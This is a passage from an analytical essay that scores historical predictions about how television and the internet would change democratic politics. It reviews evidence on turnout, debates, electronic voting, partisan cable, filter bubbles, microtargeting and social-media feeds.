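Television lowered turnout in off-year elections, the congressional elections held between presidential ones, by about 0.2 percentage points for each year after it arrived. The effect in presidential years was about a third as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gentzkow estimates that television had reduced off-year turnout outside the South by 5.6 points by 1970, half of the fall since the 1950s. He advises a great deal of caution about that total. Other reasonable versions of the calculation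 gave 4.1 to 9.5 points.

These numbers also explain why the early studies found no effect. An Iowa county that had had television for three years by the 1952 presidential election would have lost perhaps 0.2 percentage points of turnout, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between elections.

Gentzkow's explanation is that people switched to television from newspapers and radio, which were more informative. Until 1963 the evening news on CBS and NBC lasted fifteen minutes, and a typical local station spent about twenty minutes of its half-hour newscast on sport and weather. Network radio carried about seven times as much scheduled news as network television. But radio listening halved between 1950 and 1955, and newspaper circulation fell in the states that got television first. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points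 less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and about 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. They were also 25 points less likely to be able to name a candidate for the House of Representatives, an estimate that is hard to take at face value because only 26% of all respondents could name one. It also comes from a single survey rather than from changes over time.

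The pattern across elections is more persuasive. Television's effect on turnout was largest in the elections that newspapers covered and television mostly ignored. It was larger still where a station's audience was split among many congressional districts and the station could therefore give little coverage to any one race.

Robinson argued instead that television news made people give up on politics. He showed volunteers "The Selling of the Pentagon", a critical CBS documentary from 1971. Afterward, they thought the military meddled in politics and misled the public more than they had believed before, and they felt less able to influence government. In national surveys, people who relied on television news were more cynical than others with the same education or income. Robinson may be partly right, but if disillusion were the main reason people stayed at home, turnout should have fallen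 at least as much in presidential elections, which television covered constantly.

Television had a different effect in Norway, where the state broadcaster ran the only channel. The signal spread slowly up the fjords and valleys in the 1960s and 1970s, and geography mostly determined which municipalities got it early. In *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, Sorensen (2016) found that television immediately became a major source of political information, made people more interested in politics and modestly raised turnout.

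*How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2017) raises the obvious explanation, that Norway's public broadcaster carried better political coverage than America's commercial stations. Norwegians also had no other channel to switch to when the news came on. A later study of Norway supports this. Commercial cable channels spread from place to place after the government opened broadcasting to competition in 1981. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that turnout in municipal elections fell where more homes had cable, and that cable reduced people's exposure to political information.

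In Canada, public television stations lowered turnout and private ones did not, contrary to the simple rule that public television is good for turnout and commercial television bad. Until 1958 the government allowed most places only one station, either public or private, so Bühler and Dickens (2024) could compare the two. Public stations carried national programmes, while private stations carried more local news. A summary of the published version, *National Content, Local Consequences*, puts the fall in turnout at 2.1 points.

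| Place and time | What arrived | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940s to 1960s | Commercial stations with a little national news | Down about 2 points a decade in off-year elections |
| Norway, 1960s and 1970s | One state channel | Up modestly |
| Norway, after 1981 | Commercial cable channels | Down in municipal elections |
| Canada, 1950s | A public station with national programmes | Down 2.1 points |
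| Canada, 1950s | A private station with local news | No fall |

Television's effect seems to have depended on whether it told people more about the choice on their ballot than whatever it replaced. National news probably did this in Norway because Norwegians vote for party lists, so news about the parties is news about their ballot. Canadians and Americans vote for one local person, whom national news rarely mentions. This explanation is a guess from five cases, but it fits all five. Mickelson, who thought about what television could carry, predicted the wrong direction. Somebody in 1950 who had asked who would pay for American television, and what advertisers would want on it, might have predicted the right one.

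### Who won the first debate?

Kennedy and Nixon met in a Chicago studio on 26 September 1960 for the first televised debate between presidential candidates. Nixon had recently been in hospital and looked pale and sweaty. A famous story says that people who heard the debate on radio thought Nixon had won, while people who watched it thought Kennedy had. If true, the story would be a good example of image beating argument, and writers usually tell it as fact, as Vice does.

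In 1987, the communication scholars David Vancil and Sue Pendell examined the evidence that radio listeners thought Nixon had won his first 1960 debate with Kennedy. Most accounts gave no source or relied on a few conversations. The only survey they could find that compared radio and television audiences came from Sindlinger, a market research firm, and its radio listeners favoured Nixon by about two to one. But only 282 of its 2,100 or so respondents had listened on radio, and only 178 of those named a winner. Sindlinger also did not establish whom they had supported beforehand. Because 87% of homes had a television, the people still listening to radio were an unusual group. Many lived in rural, Protestant areas that leaned towards Nixon, and Kennedy was a Catholic. They may have thought Nixon won because they already preferred him.

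In a 2003 study, the political scientist James Druckman randomly assigned people to watch or only hear the first Kennedy-Nixon debate, a test nobody had run in 1960. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should not have differed in their politics, and he used participants who knew little about the original event. Viewers were more likely than listeners to say that Kennedy had won, and they relied more on personality when judging the candidates. They also learned more from the debate.

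So pictures can change who seems to win an argument, as Sarnoff expected, but that doesn't show that they did so in 1960 or that the debate decided the election. Kennedy said that television "turned the tide", and Gallup's polls had him one point behind before the debate and three ahead afterwards. But he won by about 0.2 points, so almost anything could have been decisive.

Druckman's finding about learning counts against the views of Neil Postman, the best-known critic of televised politics. Postman, a professor of education at New York University, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that each medium favours some kinds of thought. He thought people couldn't conduct serious politics on television, just as they couldn't do philosophy with smoke signals, because television needs pictures, which can't convey arguments. He contrasted televised politics with the politics of the 1850s,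 when a crowd in Peoria, Illinois, heard Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas speak for some seven hours, with a break for dinner. He also doubted that a 300-pound man like President William Howard Taft could be a candidate in the television age.

Some evidence supports Postman. The communication scholar Daniel Hallin found that the average clip of a presidential candidate speaking without interruption on network news shrank from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. But television itself can't be the cause, since it was the same medium in both years. Editors had changed how they used it. Postman also compared the best political debate of the 1850s with ordinary political debate of the 1980s, and nineteenth-century campaigns had plenty of torchlight parades and free drink. His book mostly described what had already happened, so it is hard to score as a prediction.

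### Push-button democracy

Cable companies began by bringing ordinary broadcasts to towns with bad reception. In 1970, when fewer than one American home in ten had cable, the journalist Ralph Lee Smith argued in "The Wired Nation", an article in *The Nation*, that cable could also carry newspapers, mail, banking, shopping and library material into the home, and messages back out. He wanted the federal government to commit to an electronic highway as it had to the interstate roads. Most of these services arrived about thirty years later over the internet, which reached many homes through cable companies' wires.

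Other writers focused on the return channel, reasoning that viewers who could send signals could also vote. In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that elected legislatures would give way to "semi-direct democracy", in which citizens would make many decisions themselves. He suggested letting a random sample of the public cast half the votes on a question, with elected members casting the rest. His evidence came partly from Columbus, Ohio, where Warner Cable had launched Qube in 1977, a system that gave subscribers a small box with response buttons. In the suburb of Upper Arlington, residents used it to follow a planning meeting from home and vote on the items as they came up.

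The consultant John Naisbitt reached a similar conclusion by a different method. His staff counted the column inches that local newspapers gave to each subject, and he extrapolated from the trends. In *Megatrends* (1982), he pointed to the growing number of state and local referendums and concluded that representative democracy had outlived its usefulness, because voters now learned the news as quickly as their representatives did.

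Warner stopped most of Qube's interactive programmes in 1984 because they were expensive to make and subscribers preferred films. Cable companies had also had a reason to promote two-way services, since city councils awarded the franchises. Several firms promised such systems to win a franchise and then asked to be released from the promise.

For his book *Teledemocracy* (1987), the political scientist F. Christopher Arterton studied thirteen American experiments in electronic participation, some of which held instant votes while others held discussions. In Reading, Pennsylvania, pensioners questioned local officials over a two-way cable link, and in Alaska people in remote settlements testified to legislative committees by conference call.

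Arterton found that the projects differed mainly because their organisers had different ideas of what participation was for, and much less because of the equipment. Projects that connected citizens with officials who were about to make a decision did better than those that collected votes no particular official would use. Cheaper access helped people who already wanted to take part but did little to make others want to. None of the thirteen replaced a representative body, and the useful ones mostly made an existing one easier to reach. Toffler had generalised from one evening in one suburb, when the buttons were new, to how people would behave once everybody had them.

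### More channels, more votes?

Advocates of cable in the 1970s expected dozens of channels to break the three networks' hold on public opinion, but most of the new channels carried entertainment, and viewers could now avoid the news altogether. The political scientist Markus Prior found in 2005 that with cable, people who like news learned more about politics and voted more, while people who prefer entertainment learned less and voted less.

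Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative channel, in October 1996, and its uneven spread let economists test whether one extra channel could also change how people voted. Cable companies had room for only so many channels, and companies in neighbouring towns often made different choices. By November 2000, Fox News was on cable in about 20% of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2006) compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without it. The two groups of towns had voted alike in 1996, after adjusting for other characteristics, and their votes had followed similar trends before then.

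Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns with Fox News. This came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, a small share of some 100 million, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers, though estimates reach 30% with other measures of its audience. Republican Senate candidates also gained, even in races the channel hardly covered, so it seems to have shifted viewers' politics generally, not only their opinion of Bush. Turnout rose too, most of all in Democratic districts.

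Fox News's effect on the vote in 2000 was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as those who welcomed more channels might have hoped. But the economists Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, using arbitrary differences in the channel's position in each town's cable lineup, estimated in 2017 that its effect on the Republican vote grew from about half a point in 2000 to about six points in 2008. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that television campaigns hardly change votes, but they had studied networks that all tried to offend nobody. That made business sense when there were only three networks. With fifty channels, a company could make money from a loyal minority, so a partisan channel became worth running. The same reasoning applies to governments, some of which aimed stations at other countries' citizens, as West Germany did with television that most East Germans could receive.

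### How the predictions score

Kennedy has two entries because his article makes two arguments. The first, about candidates' honesty, cannot be scored because nobody can measure how honest a candidate really is and compare that with how honest he looks. His warning about costs and consultants largely came true, but scholars still disagree about how much donors get for their money. Mickelson's prediction was about Americans, so evidence from Norway does not count in its favor. Stanton's rating is generous, because the parties lost their former role for several reasons and the link between politicians and voters that followed passed through many other people. Toffler and Naisbitt gave no firm dates, but after more than forty years no country has replaced its parliament with direct electronic voting.

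| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff, 1941: how candidates look will help to decide their popularity | 2, political practice | Argument from properties | Held up |
| Kennedy, 1959: viewers' impressions of a candidate's character will be correct | 2, political practice | Argument from properties | Cannot be scored |
| Kennedy, 1959: television's cost will put candidates in debt to donors, and public relations experts will take over campaigns | 2, political practice | Incentive analysis | Partly held up |
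| Mickelson, 1960: television will broaden democracy and give all Americans a clearer grasp of the issues | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Stanton, 1962: television will link Washington directly to the people | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Partly held up |
| Toffler, 1980, and Naisbitt, 1982: citizens' direct votes will largely replace representative government | 4, type of government | Generalising from early users (Toffler); trend extrapolation (Naisbitt) | Failed |

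## The internet and democratic politics, from 1990 to today

In the 1970s Ralph Lee Smith promised Americans an electronic highway delivered by cable television. In the early 1990s politicians and telephone companies promised them an information highway. Mark Surman's *Wired Words* finds the language of the two campaigns strikingly similar. Surman thinks the main difference was the internet, which already worked and offered an alternative to the top-down systems that cable and telephone companies planned.

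### Pool's networks and the weakening state

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had checked other people's forecasts about the telephone, made his own about computer networks in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool's "Technologies of Freedom" Turns 30* (2013), an admiring essay, reprints his description of them. Pool predicted that each nation would have its own networks, that separate American companies would own the satellite, microwave and local links, and that all of them would interconnect. Services running on them would deliver films, music, money, news, petitions and editorials. Nearly all of this happened. Pool had reasoned from both the technology and the market, as he thought Bell had about the telephone.

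His political forecast is harder to judge. He thought electronic technology was "conducive to freedom", and that only "political errors" could make the new networks less free than the printing press. Like Cantril and Allport's theory of radio, this forecast is hard to prove wrong, because any loss of freedom can be blamed on political errors.

Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom, Revisited* quotes Pool's fear that American lawmakers would mistakenly put computer networks under the rules they had written for broadcasting, which were much stricter than those for print. In 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. The Supreme Court did what Pool had hoped the courts would do and struck that rule down a year later, partly because the internet, unlike the airwaves, had room for everybody.

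Pool also expected larger changes. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) reports that one of his last writings listed "unnatural institutions" that would now begin to change, including the nation-state and large bureaucracies. Others agreed in the 1990s. Walter Wriston, who had run the bank Citicorp, argued in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* (1992) that computers joined to telecommunications were moving power away from governments, for instance from central banks to currency traders. Mark Poster, a humanities professor, wrote in 1995 that messages in cyberspace made borders ineffective, according to Elon University.

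Wriston soon had an example when currency traders forced Britain to take the pound out of Europe's exchange-rate system in September 1992, after the Bank of England had spent billions defending it. But "begin to change" is too vague to score. Stewart Brand, an early champion of personal computers, made a more easily checked claim on American television in 1995, that if strong encryption and a lot of finance both moved online, people would stop paying tax on their transactions. Both moved online, but the governments of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, still collect about a third of national income in tax, as they did in the mid-1990s.

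### Barlow's declaration

John Perry Barlow was furious about the Communications Decency Act, and on the day President Clinton signed it in February 1996, he published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Barlow was a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for online rights. He told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that nobody could coerce people online because they had no bodies there, and that property law did not apply because it was about physical things.

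A French court tested this in 2000. Yahoo's American auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbade anyone to sell, and the judge ordered the company to block French users' access to it. Yahoo said that it could not tell where its visitors were. A panel of experts concluded that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and more if it asked people their nationality. In January 2001 Yahoo banned the items from its auctions altogether.

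Governments have since enforced far more than that. In 2024 the social network X refused to obey Brazilian court orders to suspend certain accounts, and a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block it. X gave in after five and a half weeks. As Barlow said, users have no bodies online, but the companies that serve them have staff, offices, advertisers and bank accounts that courts can reach. Someone who had asked in 1996 how online services would make money could have predicted this.

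### What 1,000 people said

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* shows that Barlow's optimism was common, but that many people disagreed with it. In 2003 Janna Anderson, a professor at the university, and 65 undergraduates searched the media of the early 1990s for remarks about the future of networks. They recorded more than 4,200 statements made between 1990 and 1995 by 1,000 people, including both insiders and ordinary users.

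Many forecasters expected power to spread out. The writer George Gilder predicted in 1994 that networks of equals, with "no center at all", would replace the broadcasting companies. Peter Huber, a lawyer, predicted in *Forbes* in 1992 that politicians would become more polite once voters could talk back to them. He reasoned that the telephone rewards good listeners and television rewards performers. The psychologist Jeremy Frimer and colleagues later analyzed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019.

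Some early predictions were pessimistic. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin wrote in 1994, in a passage archived by Elon University, that advocates of electronic democracy were confusing a flood of information with reflective political exchange. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll complained that people taking extreme positions already polarised online debate. Carlton Fitzpatrick, who trained federal investigators, warned that people "bound by hate and racism" could now meet every night without leaving home, and that hate crimes would therefore increase.

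Robert Kraut, a social psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, was observing 50 families as they went online, which gave him better grounds for a forecast than most of the 1,000 forecasters had. He could see the internet making people more parochial and also introducing them to people they would never have met, and he said in 1995 that he did not know which effect would dominate.

### Grossman's two predictions

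Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News and of the American public broadcaster PBS, argued in *The Electronic Republic* (1995) that democracy was entering a third age, after the assemblies of ancient Athens and the elected parliaments of modern times. He predicted that citizens would use keypads and networked computers to take a direct, daily part in government decisions, and that representatives would have less and less room for their own judgement.

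Italy came closest to this. The comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet consultant Gianroberto Casaleggio founded the Five Star Movement in 2009 around Grillo's blog. Its members voted online on candidates, expulsions and coalitions, and in 2018 it became the largest single party in parliament with almost 33% of the vote. In September 2019 the party asked its members whether it should govern with the centre-left. About 80,000 people took part, compared with the more than 10 million Italians who had voted for the party the year before. By 2022 its share of the vote had fallen to about 15%. Italy remained a parliamentary democracy throughout.

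Online voting has spread slowly. A 2004 survey by Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked experts to respond to a prediction that by 2014 more than half of American votes would be cast online, raising turnout. By 2014 more than a dozen states let soldiers and other citizens abroad return their ballots over the internet, mostly by email, but almost no other Americans could vote that way. Estonia introduced online voting in 2005, and more than half of its votes were cast online for the first time in 2023. Turnout that year was 63.5%, almost the same as in 2019.

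Grossman also predicted that "boiler room" firms working for special interests would manufacture floods of messages that looked like grassroots opinion, and that this would become "a mainstream business". In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of these were fake. The big broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, using the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal produced another 7.7 million with a computer program.

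Both predictions concern what happens once sending an opinion to the government takes little money or effort. Grossman arrived at the first by considering what citizens could then do, and at the second by considering who would pay to pose as citizens.

### Dewar and the printing press

Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, offers the clearest test of argument by analogy, because he set out his reasoning in full. James Dewar was a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, and had funding for four weeks of work on a topic of his choice. His argument runs as follows:

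1. Printing was the first true medium by which one person could reach many.
2. Networked computers are the first by which many people can reach many.
3. Nothing in between, including radio and television, changed communication as much.
4. Printing had enormous effects on Europe, so networks will probably have enormous effects too.

He then compared how people stored, searched for, owned and acquired knowledge before and after each invention. He relied on Elizabeth Eisenstein's book for the effects of printing, and admitted that some historians disputed it. He drew several conclusions from the comparison about the decades ahead.

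Dewar expected changes as dramatic as those that came with the Reformation, the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution. It is too early to judge this prediction, because he allowed decades for the effects to become clear and thought those of printing had taken more than a century.

He also expected unintended consequences to dominate intended ones. He argued that Luther's revolt was an unintended result of printing, and that email was an unintended result of a network built for sharing computers. But every successful invention has unintended consequences, and he gave no way to tell whether they had come to dominate. His claim that the full effects would take decades to see has held up so far, since scholars were still disputing most of them in 2026. That claim is a safe one, though, and it makes his larger claim hard to check.

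Dewar advised leaving the internet unregulated, or as nearly so as possible. He reasoned that the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most, while those that suppressed it fell behind. His advice implied a forecast that the same would happen with networks. The United States fits this forecast, since it regulated the internet lightly and its companies came to lead the industry. But most of the other largest internet companies developed in China, which censors the internet more thoroughly than almost any other country.

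The historical part of the argument is also weak. Venice left its printers almost alone until 1515 but did not lead the Scientific Revolution, while England licensed its presses until 1695. Isaac Newton's *Principia* appeared in London in 1687 with a licence on its title page, signed by Samuel Pepys as president of the Royal Society.

Dewar was also wrong about copyright. He wrote that printing had given rise to it and that it "will not work on networked computers". He seemed right for some years after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999. But the record companies sued, and then licensed their music to online services that were easier to use than piracy. In 2024 the industry earned $29.6 billion worldwide, about two-thirds of it from streaming.

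| What Dewar inferred from printing | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Networks will change society as much as printing did | Cannot be scored | Time has not run out |
| Unintended consequences will dominate | Cannot be scored | Too vague |
| The full effects will take decades to see | Held up | Scholars still dispute them |
| Countries that regulate the internet least will gain most | Partly held up | Fits the United States but not China |
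| Copyright will not work on networks | Failed | Companies enforced it and sold licences |

The analogy did not help Dewar forecast adoption rates either. In what he called a very conservative picture of 2010, 50% of American households had computers and 30% were online. Official surveys show that the country had passed both figures by August 2000. In 2010, about 77% of households had a computer and 71% were online.

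His colleague Carl Builder had used the same comparison in 1993 to argue that information technology could bring down the power of the nation-state, as printing had helped bring down the power of the Catholic Church. But the Church later recovered much of what it had lost, and a prediction based on the comparison has to account for that recovery.

### Politics as usual?

By 2000 some political scientists doubted that the internet would revolutionize politics. Michael Margolis and David Resnick argued in *Politics as Usual* that parties, interest groups and big media companies were moving online and would dominate there as they did elsewhere. They described political life on the net as "mostly an extension of political life off the Net", and supported their prediction of continuity with a good deal of analysis of incentives.

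Bruce Bimber, another political scientist, had taken a middle position in 1998. He doubted that more information would make citizens more engaged, because they had always lacked interest more than information. But he thought cheap communication would help groups form quickly around single issues and then dissolve, so parties and permanent organisations would matter less. He called this "accelerated pluralism".

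Matthew Hindman's *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) tested the hope that the internet would make political voice more equal. His programs followed links across about three million web pages on topics such as abortion, gun control and Congress. In each topic a handful of sites received most of the links, and since search engines ranked pages largely by links, those sites received most of the visitors too. Political websites drew only about 0.12% of all web traffic. Over a million Americans had written political blogs, but only a few dozen of them had as many readers as a typical college newspaper, and these bloggers were more likely to be white, male and expensively educated than newspaper columnists were. The internet let anyone publish, but few people gained a larger audience, and a few large sites received most of the attention, contrary to Gilder's prediction of a network with no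 centre.

Economists studied the internet's effect on turnout by comparing places that got fast connections earlier or later. Old telephone networks made this possible. In Germany, a home more than about 4.2 kilometres of cable from its exchange could not get ordinary broadband, and engineers had placed the exchanges decades earlier for telephone service. Oliver Falck and colleagues (2014) compared towns on either side of that limit and found that broadband slightly reduced turnout and helped no party. In Britain, Alessandro Gavazza and colleagues (2019) found that it lowered turnout in local elections, especially among younger and less educated people, because these groups switched away from newspapers and radio. Gentzkow had found the same thing with American television in the 1950s.

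Filipe Campante and colleagues (2018) found that broadband lowered turnout in Italy's national elections up to 2008, but that much of the fall disappeared in 2013, when the Five Star Movement first ran nationally. People whom the internet had drawn away from ordinary politics seem to have come back when a party that had built its following online ran.

Direct appeals can also raise turnout slightly. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed 61 million American users a reminder to vote. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records and found that users who also saw pictures of friends who had voted were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no reminder. They estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly among friends of the people who saw it.

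Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) found much larger effects from mobile internet. They matched the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing, with Gallup interviews of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell in regions that gained 3G, compared with other regions of the same country in the same year, but only where the state did not censor the internet. Corruption scandals also raised people's estimates of corruption more in regions with 3G, so part of what people were learning was true.

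The same researchers looked at European elections. Over a decade, the arrival of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by about 4.7 percentage points on average. Populist parties of the right and left each gained roughly four points, and other opposition parties gained nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the "politics as usual" view and fits Bimber's better, since the gains went to newer and looser movements. It also partly supports both the optimists and the pessimists of 1995. Voters became better informed about their rulers' misconduct, and many of them used the information to elect parties that the optimists would not have liked.

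### What the experts expected of 2020

Elon University and the Pew Research Center continued to ask experts about the future after 2004, including four rounds of questions about 2020 that ran from 2005 to 2011. When 2020 arrived, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the forecasts in *Predicting the Internet*. The researchers invited the experts, who chose whether to reply, so the survey percentages describe only those who did.

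In 2009–10 the experts were asked to choose between two descriptions of 2020. In the first, online cooperation had made governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive. In the second, these institutions still worked mostly as they had in the twentieth century. Of the experts, 72% chose the first and 26% the second. Looking back, Vogels and colleagues called the outcome mixed. Governments had become more responsive in most countries by 2019, but most Americans doubted that their own representatives listened, and fake messages made it harder for officials to know what the public wanted. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who had expected people to be governing themselves by 2020, said he was surprised how slowly it had all happened.

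The experts did better on tolerance. In 2007–08, 56% rejected the statement that by 2020 the internet would have made people significantly more tolerant, with less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. They were right about those measures. The FBI counted 7,783 hate-crime incidents in 2008 and 8,263 in 2020, although many police forces report badly or not at all. Tolerance did grow in other ways. In Gallup's polls, Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% to 67% over the same years. Rejecting a statement like that one is also easier than making a forecast, because the whole statement is false if any part of it is.

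One of the sceptics, Christine Boese, whose doctoral thesis was on extreme argument in online groups, predicted in 2007–08 that the internet would strengthen the extremes and shrink the middle. In 2020 she said her prediction had been too mild, because she had expected people's manners to stop the quarrel from spreading offline. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had been hopeful, said that he and his colleagues had treated the internet as a source of information and entirely missed its effect on emotion.

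Expectations later became more pessimistic. Richard Gibson notes in the *Hedgehog Review* that nearly half of almost a thousand respondents to a later Elon and Pew survey expected digital technology mostly to weaken democracy by 2030. He traces the earlier hopes back more than half a century, to computer and social scientists who thought computers could help democracy, for instance by improving polls. One of them, J. C. R. Licklider, was calling for "computer power to the people" by 1979, and Gibson finds similar hopes again with blogs and then social media. In his view, they rested on two false assumptions, that everyone would become a good online citizen and that the internet would stay an open marketplace of ideas. The first came from generalising from early users, many of whom did enjoy long written arguments about public affairs. Expert survey results mostly reflect what well-informed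 people think at the time, and change as their opinions do.

### Filter bubbles

In *Republic.com* (2001), Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, worried that the internet would split up public conversation. If people could choose only the news they liked, he argued, they would hear echoes of their own opinions, and groups of like-minded people who talk only to each other tend to become more extreme. The activist Eli Pariser extended the argument in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He wrote that users no longer had to choose, because Google and Facebook earned money by guessing what each person would click on, and that each person would end up in "a unique universe of information".

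The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used browsing records from 2009 to measure how much the news sites visited by conservative and liberal Americans differed. The average conservative visited sites whose audience was 60.6% conservative, and the average liberal visited sites whose audience was 53.1% conservative. This gap of 7.5 points was larger than the gap for cable television (3.3) but smaller than the gaps for national newspapers (10.4) and for the people with whom Americans discussed politics face to face (39.4). Most people got their online news from a few large sites with politically mixed audiences.

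Feeds later became the main route to news for many people. In 2015 Facebook's own researchers followed 10 million American users who stated their politics. They found that the ranking program removed about 5% of the opposing news that conservatives would otherwise have seen from their friends, and about 8% for liberals. People's choice of friends had already removed far more of it. Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) similarly found that Google's results were less partisan than the sites users went on to visit.

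Filter bubbles exist, but they are weak for most people, and much of the filtering comes from users' own choices. Pariser was right that companies would tailor what people saw, but he assumed that agreement keeps people clicking, when outrage at the other side does so at least as well.

### Cambridge Analytica and targeted advertising

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The firm had claimed it could infer voters' personalities from such data and tailor advertisements to them. Many commentators concluded that such microtargeting had helped decide the 2016 election and would decide others.

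There was some evidence that matching advertisements to personality could work. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published experiments on more than 3 million Facebook users in which such matching led to up to 50% more purchases. But the advertisements were for products such as cosmetics, and very few people bought anything whether or not the advertisement matched their personality. Britain's data regulator, which had seized Cambridge Analytica's equipment, reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology.

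The tests on voters were discouraging for anyone selling the service:

- Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of how much advertising and canvassing persuade people in general elections was zero.
- Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a real campaign against Trump in 2020, which spent $8.9 million on online advertisements aimed at 2 million voters in five states. Turnout did not measurably change overall.
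- Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting itself. On one issue, choosing the message to suit the person persuaded about 70% more people than sending everybody the best single message, and on another it brought no clear gain. Knowing one fact about a person, such as their party, worked as well as knowing several.
- Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. It made no detectable difference to what they knew, whom they liked or whether they voted.

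The prediction that microtargeting would decide elections failed. Very close elections are a partial exception, because almost anything can decide them, as with Fox News and Florida in 2000. Allcott and colleagues also found that campaigns aimed most of their advertisements at people who already supported them, often to ask for money. Cheap fundraising may have changed politics more than persuasion did, but it caused much less alarm. A later section covers newer claims about persuasive messages written by AI.

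### Do feeds polarise people?

Americans' dislike of the opposing party rose steeply after 1980, and much of the rise came before Facebook existed. By the late 2010s many writers nevertheless blamed social media. In 2017 Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that polarisation had grown most among Americans over 75, a group in which fewer than one in five used social media in 2012. They later compared twelve rich countries over forty years and found that partisan dislike had fallen in six of them, although people in all twelve had gone online.

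Experiments provide more direct evidence. Before the 2020 election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design tests on users who agreed to take part. Meta paid for its side of the work, and the academics had final say over what they published.

| What the researchers changed in 2020 | Who took part | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Showed newest posts first for three months, instead of Meta's ranking | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | None detected |
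| Cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months | About 23,000 Facebook users | None detected |
| Removed reshared posts for three months | About 23,000 Facebook users | None detected |
| Paid people to leave the platform for six weeks | About 20,000 Facebook and 15,000 Instagram users | None detected |

When feeds showed the newest posts first, users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. They also spent much less time on the platforms, but their opinions did not change.

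These results have limits. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use. Changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the experiments could miss any effect of feeds on how politicians and journalists behave. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had used emergency measures around the election to reduce untrustworthy news, so the ordinary feed used for comparison was not entirely typical. In an earlier experiment, Allcott and other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. Participants' views on political issues became less polarised, though they also knew less about the news.

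Two newer experiments on X found effects as well. In one, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up for some users and down for others. Users who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers said these shifts were similar in size to about three years of change in the national trend, but nobody knows how long they lasted.

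In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to its ranked feed or to one with the newest posts first. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held somewhat more conservative views on several questions, such as the criminal investigations into Trump, but did not dislike the other party any more than before. The views of people who had switched away from the ranked feed did not become less conservative, probably because the ranking had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. This could also explain why turning off the ranking on Facebook in 2020 had so little effect.

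A feed's effect depends on what its owner's algorithm promotes, just as the effect of German radio depended on who wrote the programmes. Predictions about "social media" in general don't account for this.

### The error both sides made

The optimists of the 1990s thought that access to information would make citizens engaged, and the pessimists of the 2010s thought that exposure to bad information would make them extreme. Both assumed that people spend much of their online time on politics and absorb what they find. But most people see little about politics online and already have political opinions. Hindman found that political websites received about a tenth of one percent of traffic, and in the 2020 Facebook study, political content made up about 7% of what users saw.

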